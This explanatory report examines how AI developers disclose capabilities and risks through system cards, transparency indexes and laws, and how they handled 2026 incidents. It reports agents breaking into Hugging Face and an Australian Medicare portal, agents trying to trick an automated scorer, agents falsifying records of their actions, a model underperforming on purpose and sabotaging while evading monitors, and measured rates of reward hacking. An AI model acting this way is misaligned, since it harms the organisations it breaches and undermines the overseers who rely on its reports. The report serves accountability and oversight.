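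Wang and colleagues want future commitments to state a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Duties should fit the company's role, as in a 2024 set of White House commitments on sexual images, which gave Meta and Microsoft different tasks. Companies could also publish a report after six months on what they had done about each promise. That would make scoring easier, but practices that are unsafe to publish would still need another kind of check. An embedded evaluator could confirm, for instance, that a company has a working programme against insider threats without revealing how to get around it.

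## Model reports: what developers publish about abilities and dangers

Much of the evidence behind those scores comes from system cards, the reports in which developers describe a model's abilities, tests, dangers and safeguards. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards" in 2019 as short documents to accompany a trained model. Some system cards now run to more than 200 pages. A careful reader can learn a lot from one, but the developer usually chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides which results to publish.

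### How to read a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is one of the long reports. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users can use Mythos, which will help with more work in biology and cybersecurity. The card has about 30 pages on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and automated AI research, 14 on cyberattacks, almost 50 on alignment, 27 on the model's possible welfare and 40 on its abilities. It has less than a page on training data and methods.

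The meaning of a test result depends heavily on which version of the model the developer tested. Anthropic tests the finished product and also some versions without safeguards. Tests without safeguards estimate what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting around the filters, while tests with safeguards estimate what an ordinary user could do. If a developer reported only the results with safeguards, a low score could mean that the model is harmless or only that the filters work.

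Readers also need something to compare a score with, such as a fixed danger threshold, a human expert or the previous model. Comparing with the previous model is easiest but can mislead, because small gains compound. If five successive models are each 10% more capable than the one before, the fifth is 61% more capable than the model before the first (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61). Anthropic's separate risk reports partly address this problem. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months, assessing its security and safeguards as well as its models. Outsiders can read only a redacted version of the August 2026 report.

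### Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, it could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, but not new ones, which would require it to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic reached this judgement partly because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which it had placed below the threshold for new weapons "with some uncertainty", so the judgement about Opus 5.5 is uncertain too.

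Anthropic also reports that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of its development because of AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. One of the testers, METR (2026), explains in a summary included in the card that it had access to the model for ten business days and tested its abilities on five tasks. It didn't try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assess the model's alignment. METR worked without payment and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off. The testing therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion but doesn't establish it.

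METR later estimated from inside Anthropic that the pace had doubled. If AI caused about 80% of that increase, it alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, just under the level Anthropic looks for. But METR's range was wide, and its estimate may not measure quite the same thing as Anthropic's figures.

Anthropic includes some unflattering results in the card. Opus 5.5 was slightly more likely than Opus 5 to answer a harmful question, mainly about illegal substances, and did worse in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), leads instead with the model's scores on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which simulates thousands of situations.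 Those scores were the best of any model. The two accounts are compatible, but customers are more likely to read the launch page.

A percentage reduction is also hard to interpret without the original rate. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that in one evaluation the model tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5. If Opus 5 tried in 10% of runs, the new rate would be 1.5%, but if it tried in 0.1%, the new rate would be 0.015%. A rate of 1.5% would worry a company that leaves the model working overnight, as one early tester did for over 18 hours.

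OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra is much shorter. It lists seven points and introduces a full system card. The table compares it with Anthropic's account of Opus 5.5.

| Subject | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Matches or beats Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every test reported; no sign of novel offensive abilities | Reaches OpenAI's Critical level: with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems |
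| Biological and chemical weapons | Could help with known weapons, not new ones | Not in the overview |
| Automated AI research | No sustained doubling of pace | Not in the overview |
| Alignment | Risk of catastrophic harm "low" | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation |
| What got worse | Some refusals of harmful requests | OpenAI's ability to monitor its reasoning |

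The last row contains the most important finding in OpenAI's overview. Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being caught. OpenAI stresses that these were mostly adversarial tests and that Astra breaks security and safety rules less often overall. Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported a similar ability in Mythos 5.1 and described it as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

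OpenAI deserves credit for putting this on the first page, but the overview contains few figures. OpenAI repeatedly describes Astra as "significantly" better, and readers have to open the full card to find out by how much. In *GPT 5.5*, Thezvi called the card for an earlier OpenAI model stingy compared with Anthropic's. But length doesn't guarantee good evidence. In *Claude Opus 5*, Thezvi complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests are saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish between strong models, so the verdict depends on the staff's impressions.

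Outside testers work under OpenAI's conditions too. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. In return, METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, which ordinary customers can't see.

Developers sometimes change model cards after publishing them. OpenAI (2026) corrected Astra's scores on a health test almost three weeks after launch because it had configured the test wrongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained the model only on a reasoning test's public training questions, when it had also used the public test questions. (The reported scores came from a third, private set.) In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed a commitment about "all future models" above a certain level to "all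 future frontier models", explaining that the commitment originally had this wording. Readers can check all three corrections in public change logs. Without these logs, probably nobody would notice if a company narrowed a promise by one word.

Outsiders can also run their own tests after release. The start-up Gray Swan now does so with 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. In its tests of reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well instead of doing the task, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it processed. A company's general reputation for safety is evidently a poor guide to a particular model. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations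 itself, though it is also developing benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests.

### Three releases that came without a report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card, and opened it to free users within a week. A Google product head told TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model's safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available. In mid-April Google published a six-page card, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology called "meager", and at the end of the month it published a fuller version. In a technical report in June, Google disclosed that the model had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

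In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set deadlines for its safety reports, and to name the outside bodies that test each model. Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those it made in Seoul.

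Google had a reasonable defence on the wording, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for reports on individual models. Its argument that the release was "experimental" is much less convincing, because people can misuse a model as soon as they have access to it, whatever the company calls the release. A warning about cyberattacks is most useful when that access begins.

OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1, which it released to software developers in April 2025. It said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, later added that it didn't surpass the company's o3 model in intelligence. A weaker model is unlikely to add dangerous abilities, but it can still behave worse. The researcher Owain Evans reported that after training on insecure computer code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than the older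 GPT-4o did.

xAI couldn't make the same argument about Grok 4, which Elon Musk presented in July 2025 as the smartest AI in the world. The company released it without a card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly. They worked for competitors, one of which had just skipped a card itself, but the complaint was fair. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The public couldn't see any results until xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

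All three companies have since improved. In November 2025 Google published a model card and a separate report on severe risks for Gemini 3 Pro, and xAI published a card for Grok 4.1. OpenAI now covers related models in appendices to a main card, as it did for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the Astra card. It could have done the same for GPT-4.1 with little effort. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release, as well as periodic risk reports.

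### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

System cards mostly describe how a model behaves. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT also examine what went into the model and what happens after its release. The latest edition of their index, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 41, down 17 points from 2024, though the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives it as 40.

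Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and the models' use and effects after release. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. DeepSeek and Meta both scored badly even though they publish model weights.

The fall in the average exaggerates how much less companies disclose. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, the researchers added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. They also scored some companies for the first time. Without two of these, xAI and Midjourney, the average would be about 45, still well below 58. The new companies also can't explain Meta's fall from 60 to 31, though the stricter criteria might explain part of it. In the first edition, in 2023, the best of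 ten companies scored only 54 and the worst 12, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

Cooperation may also have affected the scores, because a company that fills in its own report can disclose something new. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies, including IBM, Google and OpenAI, submitted their own reports, while the researchers had to compile the other six, including Anthropic's and xAI's. The edition assessed models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3, so it provides little evidence about the cards of autumn 2026. It also measures something different from what the cards report, because a company can describe a model's dangers at length and still withhold information about its training data, as Anthropic does.

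### What the law now requires

Laws now require some of the model reporting that developers promised. The most direct example is California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (its main duties appear at the beginning of this reference). Anthropic now lists SB 53 and the European Union's requirements among the rules its compliance framework is meant to satisfy.

SB 53 would probably have required reports for some of the 2025 releases but not all. Grok 4 would almost certainly have needed one at launch, since outside estimates of its training compute are well above the law's threshold. GPT-4.1 may have been below it, in which case OpenAI would not have had to publish one. The law exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, so Google could have argued that it was only testing Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a judge would have been hard to persuade once anyone could use the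 model for free.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. One way to comply with the Act is to follow a voluntary code of practice, but companies that refuse to sign it must still obey the Act.

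| Law | What the public gets | What only officials get | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers' safety frameworks; a report with each new frontier model | Assessments of internal use; incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety reports where needed to deal with systemic risks | Technical documentation; full safety reports; incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
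| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and model reports, much as in California | Incident reports | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law for large developers, and apparently adds regular outside audits. The main weakness of the other American laws is that officials mostly have to rely on what a company tells them, and audits would address that.

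The European training-data summary covers one of the subjects that companies disclosed least about, according to the transparency index. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires a similar summary. Developers must tell European regulators how much compute they used, but they don't have to tell the public. Disclosing how models are used and what impact they have after release is still mostly voluntary.

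The incident rules in California's SB 53 are narrow. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California might therefore not require a developer to report an agent that broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody.

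In California and New York, the state attorney general can sue a developer over a false statement. The European Commission can fine a developer for giving it incorrect or misleading information. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, 600 times the California penalty for one violation. Because California has a good-faith exception, a prosecutor there would need internal evidence that the company knew the statement was false or had no reasonable basis for it. Anthropic is a listed company, so investor lawsuits may be the bigger threat to it.

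### What developers may withhold

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one, and a description of a working jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) would show others how to use it. Details of how a company protects its weights would help thieves. Published test questions can end up in the next model's training data and make its scores on them meaningless. Training methods are also trade secrets that are expensive to develop. The American laws therefore allow redactions, and the EU requires its officials to keep confidential information secret.

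The company making a claim also decides which evidence outsiders can see. If it reports that a model gave little help with a weapon but redacts the details of the experiment, readers can't tell whether six people took part or 200, or whether they had a day or a month. The legal grounds for redacting a result are the same whether it is good or bad. SB 53 requires companies to justify their redactions, but this helps only a little because the need for secrecy also limits how much they can explain.

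These reasons justify less secrecy than companies sometimes claim. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning how many people took part in an experiment, how long they had, who ran it or how large the effect was. A company could report that novices completed 40% of the steps with the model and 25% without it, and leave out what the steps were. Readers could then judge the size of the effect and the strength of the evidence. Such figures also reveal very little about how a company trained its model, so protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to withhold them.

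Someone outside the company needs to see the details that are too dangerous to publish. California makes developers keep an unredacted copy of their reports, which helps investigators after something has gone wrong but does little for the public before then. The EU's code is better here, since its signatories send their full safety reports to the regulator by default. That helps only if the regulator has staff who can read hundreds of technical pages before the next model replaces the one they describe. Reports can come in quick succession, as when Anthropic published its cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart.

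## How developers disclosed their safety incidents of 2026

In 2026 developers had to explain unplanned events as well as the planned tests that system cards cover. In the best-documented cases, OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' computers without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify the victims of such a breach, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The incidents therefore show fairly well what companies disclose when disclosure is voluntary.

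A company can disclose an incident late because its monitoring missed it, or because it noticed the incident and chose to wait before telling anyone. The table gives the total delay for four cases. Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Public heard | Who spoke first | Event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | 5 days, or 10 until OpenAI's own statement |
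| OpenAI and Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Australia's prime minister | 97 days |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| Google, during a test | May | By September | September | The press | Three to five months |

Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached the three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. Meta made a statement on 5 August, but the date of the event is too uncertain to calculate a delay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all made statements within 20 days of Hugging Face's announcement. Either that announcement led them to search their records, or admitting an incident was easier once another company had done so. Google confirmed its case only after a press report.

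Only OpenAI's two cases have enough dates to separate late detection from late disclosure.

| Incident | Event to knowledge | Knowledge to telling those affected | Telling them to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | About 1 day | None; Hugging Face had already gone public |
| Medicare | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 14 days |

### Hugging Face found the attack first

Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI didn't yet know that the agents were its own. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

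An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it learned that it was responsible for the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), citing a talk OpenAI gave in August, reports that the company learned this when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. Judging by these dates, OpenAI was slow to notice its involvement, but it announced it on 21 July, the day after finding out.

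Disclosure looks slower if the early warnings count as knowledge. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. A law that starts the disclosure deadline when a company "knows" about an incident would have to define whether one team's observation counts as knowledge.

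OpenAI's first statement was also incomplete. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the models involved as "pre-release", which suggested that customers might soon be using it. A week later the company said that this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that the agents had also used accounts at four other services. OpenAI had called its findings preliminary, and it dated each update on the same page, so readers can see what changed. Waiting for a complete account would have delayed the disclosure by at least a week.

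### Medicare: weeks to notice, then weeks to tell

In June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the best timeline, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

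The dates that people usually cite, 18 June and 10 September, are 84 days apart. But the first is the American date and the second is the Australian one, so the real gap between the breach and OpenAI's notice is 83 days. (KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) puts the breach on 18 July, which makes OpenAI look a month quicker than it was.)

About two-thirds of the 83 days passed before OpenAI detected the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted the company to review its agents' past activity. OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August.

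The other 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI said it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. During that time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September and didn't mention the breach. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia, doesn't establish whether Altman knew about it by then. If he didn't, OpenAI's security staff had gone almost three weeks without telling him that the company had broken into an allied government's website.

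OpenAI finally sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to a public address for reporting security problems. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message about 35 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it, so the government was responsible for some of the later delay. Officials weren't confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two days later. Like OpenAI, the government wanted to understand the facts before it spoke, but it took days rather than the weeks OpenAI took.

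A week before Albanese's announcement, OpenAI published a new framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases, but left out the Medicare case. There was a decent reason to omit it, because publicising a weakness in a live website can help other attackers until the owner fixes it. That justifies a delay in telling the public, but the owner still needs to be told so that it can fix the weakness.

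The government's early account was also too reassuring. Marles said in September that the agent's visits to three other government websites appeared entirely normal. The documents from November show that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

### OpenAI's testimony in Sydney

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee on 6 October and began with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* notes that Altman had declined to attend. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed reporting the breach because it wanted more facts and because its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts. He called this "not good enough" and said OpenAI had learned that it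 is better to notify people even with partial information.

Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese had already asked investigators to find out why the government's systems missed the breach. Hugging Face caught its intruders within days, but it is a technology company with its own AI tools. Most organisations an agent might break into are probably more like Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and would depend on the developer to tell them about a breach.

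By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The public knows very little about most of these cases. OpenAI was still reviewing tests back to November 2025, which involved about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. An incident from the start of that period could have gone unnoticed for 11 months, and some of the delays may be longer than the one over Medicare.

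There was some evidence of improvement, though from only one case. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the week before the hearing, OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, far sooner than the earlier 29 days.

Kwon's testimony needed at least one correction. He said he didn't think OpenAI had used AI to write the Medicare email but would check. Guardian Australia then reported that staff had used AI for parts of the wording and that people had reviewed the final text. The error matters little in itself, but it shows that a senior executive may not know the details of a notice his company is apologising for.

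Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same committee that the company's own review of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no similar breach of an Australian government website.

### What the outside investigators could see

On 26 August METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published their own account of the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

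METR and Redwood's main contribution was to correct OpenAI's account of the agents' motive. In July OpenAI had said the agents broke in to get the answers to a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automated scorer. This is more worrying than ordinary cheating because developers rely on automated scorers to supervise their models. By 26 August OpenAI's account, partly informed by the outside work, included the agents' interest in the scorer.

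The investigators also reported that about 1,200 agents communicated when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 joined the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, they found agents attempting concealment by deliberately falsifying some record of their own actions, though only in small and obvious trials. OpenAI's summary doesn't include concealment among the four patterns of misbehaviour it lists as being behind the incident.

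But OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered. METR and Redwood couldn't examine the warnings during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or how well OpenAI had investigated. So they couldn't find out why nobody acted on what the team saw in late May, the most important question for judging how OpenAI handles incidents.

They also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and shared a much larger one. OpenAI cooperated well, but a team that had left after the two days originally planned would have understood the intrusion much less well.

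The final set was too large for the three researchers to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the same model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text, apart from the broad terms of the engagement. METR says that any removal important to the conclusions is noted in the text. Readers have to trust METR about this, which is easier than trusting OpenAI alone.

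Hugging Face's post-mortem of 29 July was the only detailed account based on the victim's own records. Forlini found it more technical than OpenAI's report, which left out the instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents. But a victim can see only what happened on its own systems. Air accident investigators avoid both problems because the law gives them access to the evidence, and nothing similar exists for AI.

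METR wants developers to log safety incidents systematically and have outsiders investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents than the famous ones, across all the major AI companies, so the famous cases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Evaluators embedded in the companies might find others sooner if the companies let them see the logs.

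### Inquiries, and what the companies changed

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced a regulator that could impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. He told reporters that companies would have to report misbehaviour by their models, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the published recommendation is only that the government "consider" this. The government didn't release the review's findings, so the public can't see how it judged its own nine-day delay.

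In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported. On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

OpenAI changed the most. It now monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company also has clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run, which addresses the failure in May. It promised to notify victims immediately, and announced an Australian task force with its apology in late September (The Queenslander,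 *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying the same incident, so a new incident would be a harder test. The method is also less reliable with GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning reveals less.

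Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to a company post of 31 August. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he may not have been referring to the events behind Meta's August statement.

### Whether openness was punished

OpenAI disclosed more than its competitors and attracted the most official attention, but it has faced fairly minor consequences. Australian police opened no criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* predicts no consequences for OpenAI over Medicare. Albanese criticised the company mainly for taking too long and notifying the wrong people, rather than for its openness. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation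 began before the disclosure, so it can't be a punishment for it. Anthropic disclosed its three breaches in July and was still able to list its shares in November.

A fair comparison would include companies that found an incident and said nothing, but nobody can identify those. Their incentive is easy to describe, though. Silence is cheaper for a company when:

*chance of discovery × cost of being caught hiding it < cost of disclosing it*

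Suppose disclosing an incident does a company 2 units of harm, through bad press and official questions, and being caught hiding it does 10. The company then expects less harm from silence if the chance of discovery is below 20%. Kwon's answer about Medicare suggests that the chance can be low when the victim has weak monitoring. But it isn't zero, because journalists can also find out, as Google's case shows.

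Australia expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. If that halved the cost of disclosure in this example, a company would be better off staying silent only if its chance of being found out were below 10%. OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome mandatory reporting because the rules would set clear expectations. They would also force competitors that disclose less to disclose as much as OpenAI does.

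Outside investigators face a related pressure. METR admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting researchers in, and that this worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

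## What developers tell the public about benefits, jobs and progress

A company may have to announce an incident before it is ready, because the victim or a journalist might do so first. With good news, it can choose the date, the wording and which outsiders see the evidence early. In September and October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made large claims about an enzyme, a reasoning test and a collection of mathematics papers. Outsiders have since been able to check some of these claims much more thoroughly than others.

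### Claude and the enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in DNA databases, which the company called ART. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA, and they come from viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene is next to a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA sequences. This layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind the best-known gene-editing tools.

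Anthropic's scientists asked roughly 950 Claude agents to look for interesting reverse transcriptases. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that in 21 hours the agents narrowed more than 200,000 known enzymes to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent noticed repeats while reading raw DNA, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions of them.

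Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The table combines his account from The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) with the publication history from Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026).

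| Part of the finding | Published before Anthropic's report? | Mestre's account |
|---|---|---|
| The enzyme | Yes, in a 2021 paper on a virus from American pig farms | He came across it in 2022, and a 2023 patent filing covers it |
| The repeats and the partner gene | Apparently not | His group found them more than a year earlier |
| High levels of RNA from the repeats during infection | The data came from a 2022 experiment | His group had analysed the same data a year earlier |

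Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system. That can be true even if Mestre is right, because his group hadn't published its work. But Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that he and others had been discussing these enzymes with Mestre for years.

The more serious question is whether Claude had learned about the system from Mestre, who had shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with Claude. Anthropic says it didn't train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists can't read them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that nobody has established that Anthropic used his work. Mestre says he can't prove it either. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says a more plausible explanation is that the search involved more human direction and prior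 knowledge than the word "autonomous" suggests.

Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five reverse transcriptases as examples and didn't publish the exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

However, Anthropic has decent evidence that Claude could have detected the repeats without help. Infobae describes a test that gave seven Anthropic models the same DNA sequences. When the prompt included the DNA text, the four most capable models detected the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. The test doesn't explain how the agents chose this family out of 200,000 enzymes, which is where a hint would have helped most. Anthropic could address that by publishing the prompts and full session logs, and by repeating the search with a model trained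 before Mestre's group found the repeats.

The claims were also bolder outside the technical report. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues conclude in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that AI can "initiate biological discoveries", which is reasonable. Dario Amodei wrote on X that the system "could represent a new gene editing mechanism", and shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after the announcement. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and no journal has reviewed the work. The technical report's more modest wording is easier to defend, but far fewer people will read it.

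### Astra's two scores on one test

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it said the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a model into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules. Astra scored 99.9% or 62.7% depending on the harness, the software that shows the model each game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two harnesses differed.

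With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, roughly like a person who forgets all their thinking after every move except what they wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long sessions (compaction).

Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. The adapter run at high reasoning cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

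OpenAI had argued for these settings in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them, the developer didn't build them for the test, and the settings and cost are clearly reported. So 99.9% is a valid result for Astra on OpenAI's own system, but 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models from different companies, and by that measure the test isn't saturated.

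The most widely shared comparison was more misleading than either number because it mixed test setups. It set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness, which made the score appear to have risen almost thirteenfold. With the Standard harness for both models, the rise is about eightfold. Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's preferred settings, which would make the rise less than threefold, although OpenAI ran that test itself and perhaps used different games. Sol's own rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, which doesn't match the "tripled" in OpenAI's title. The Next Web acknowledges that its launch coverage made the mixed comparison.

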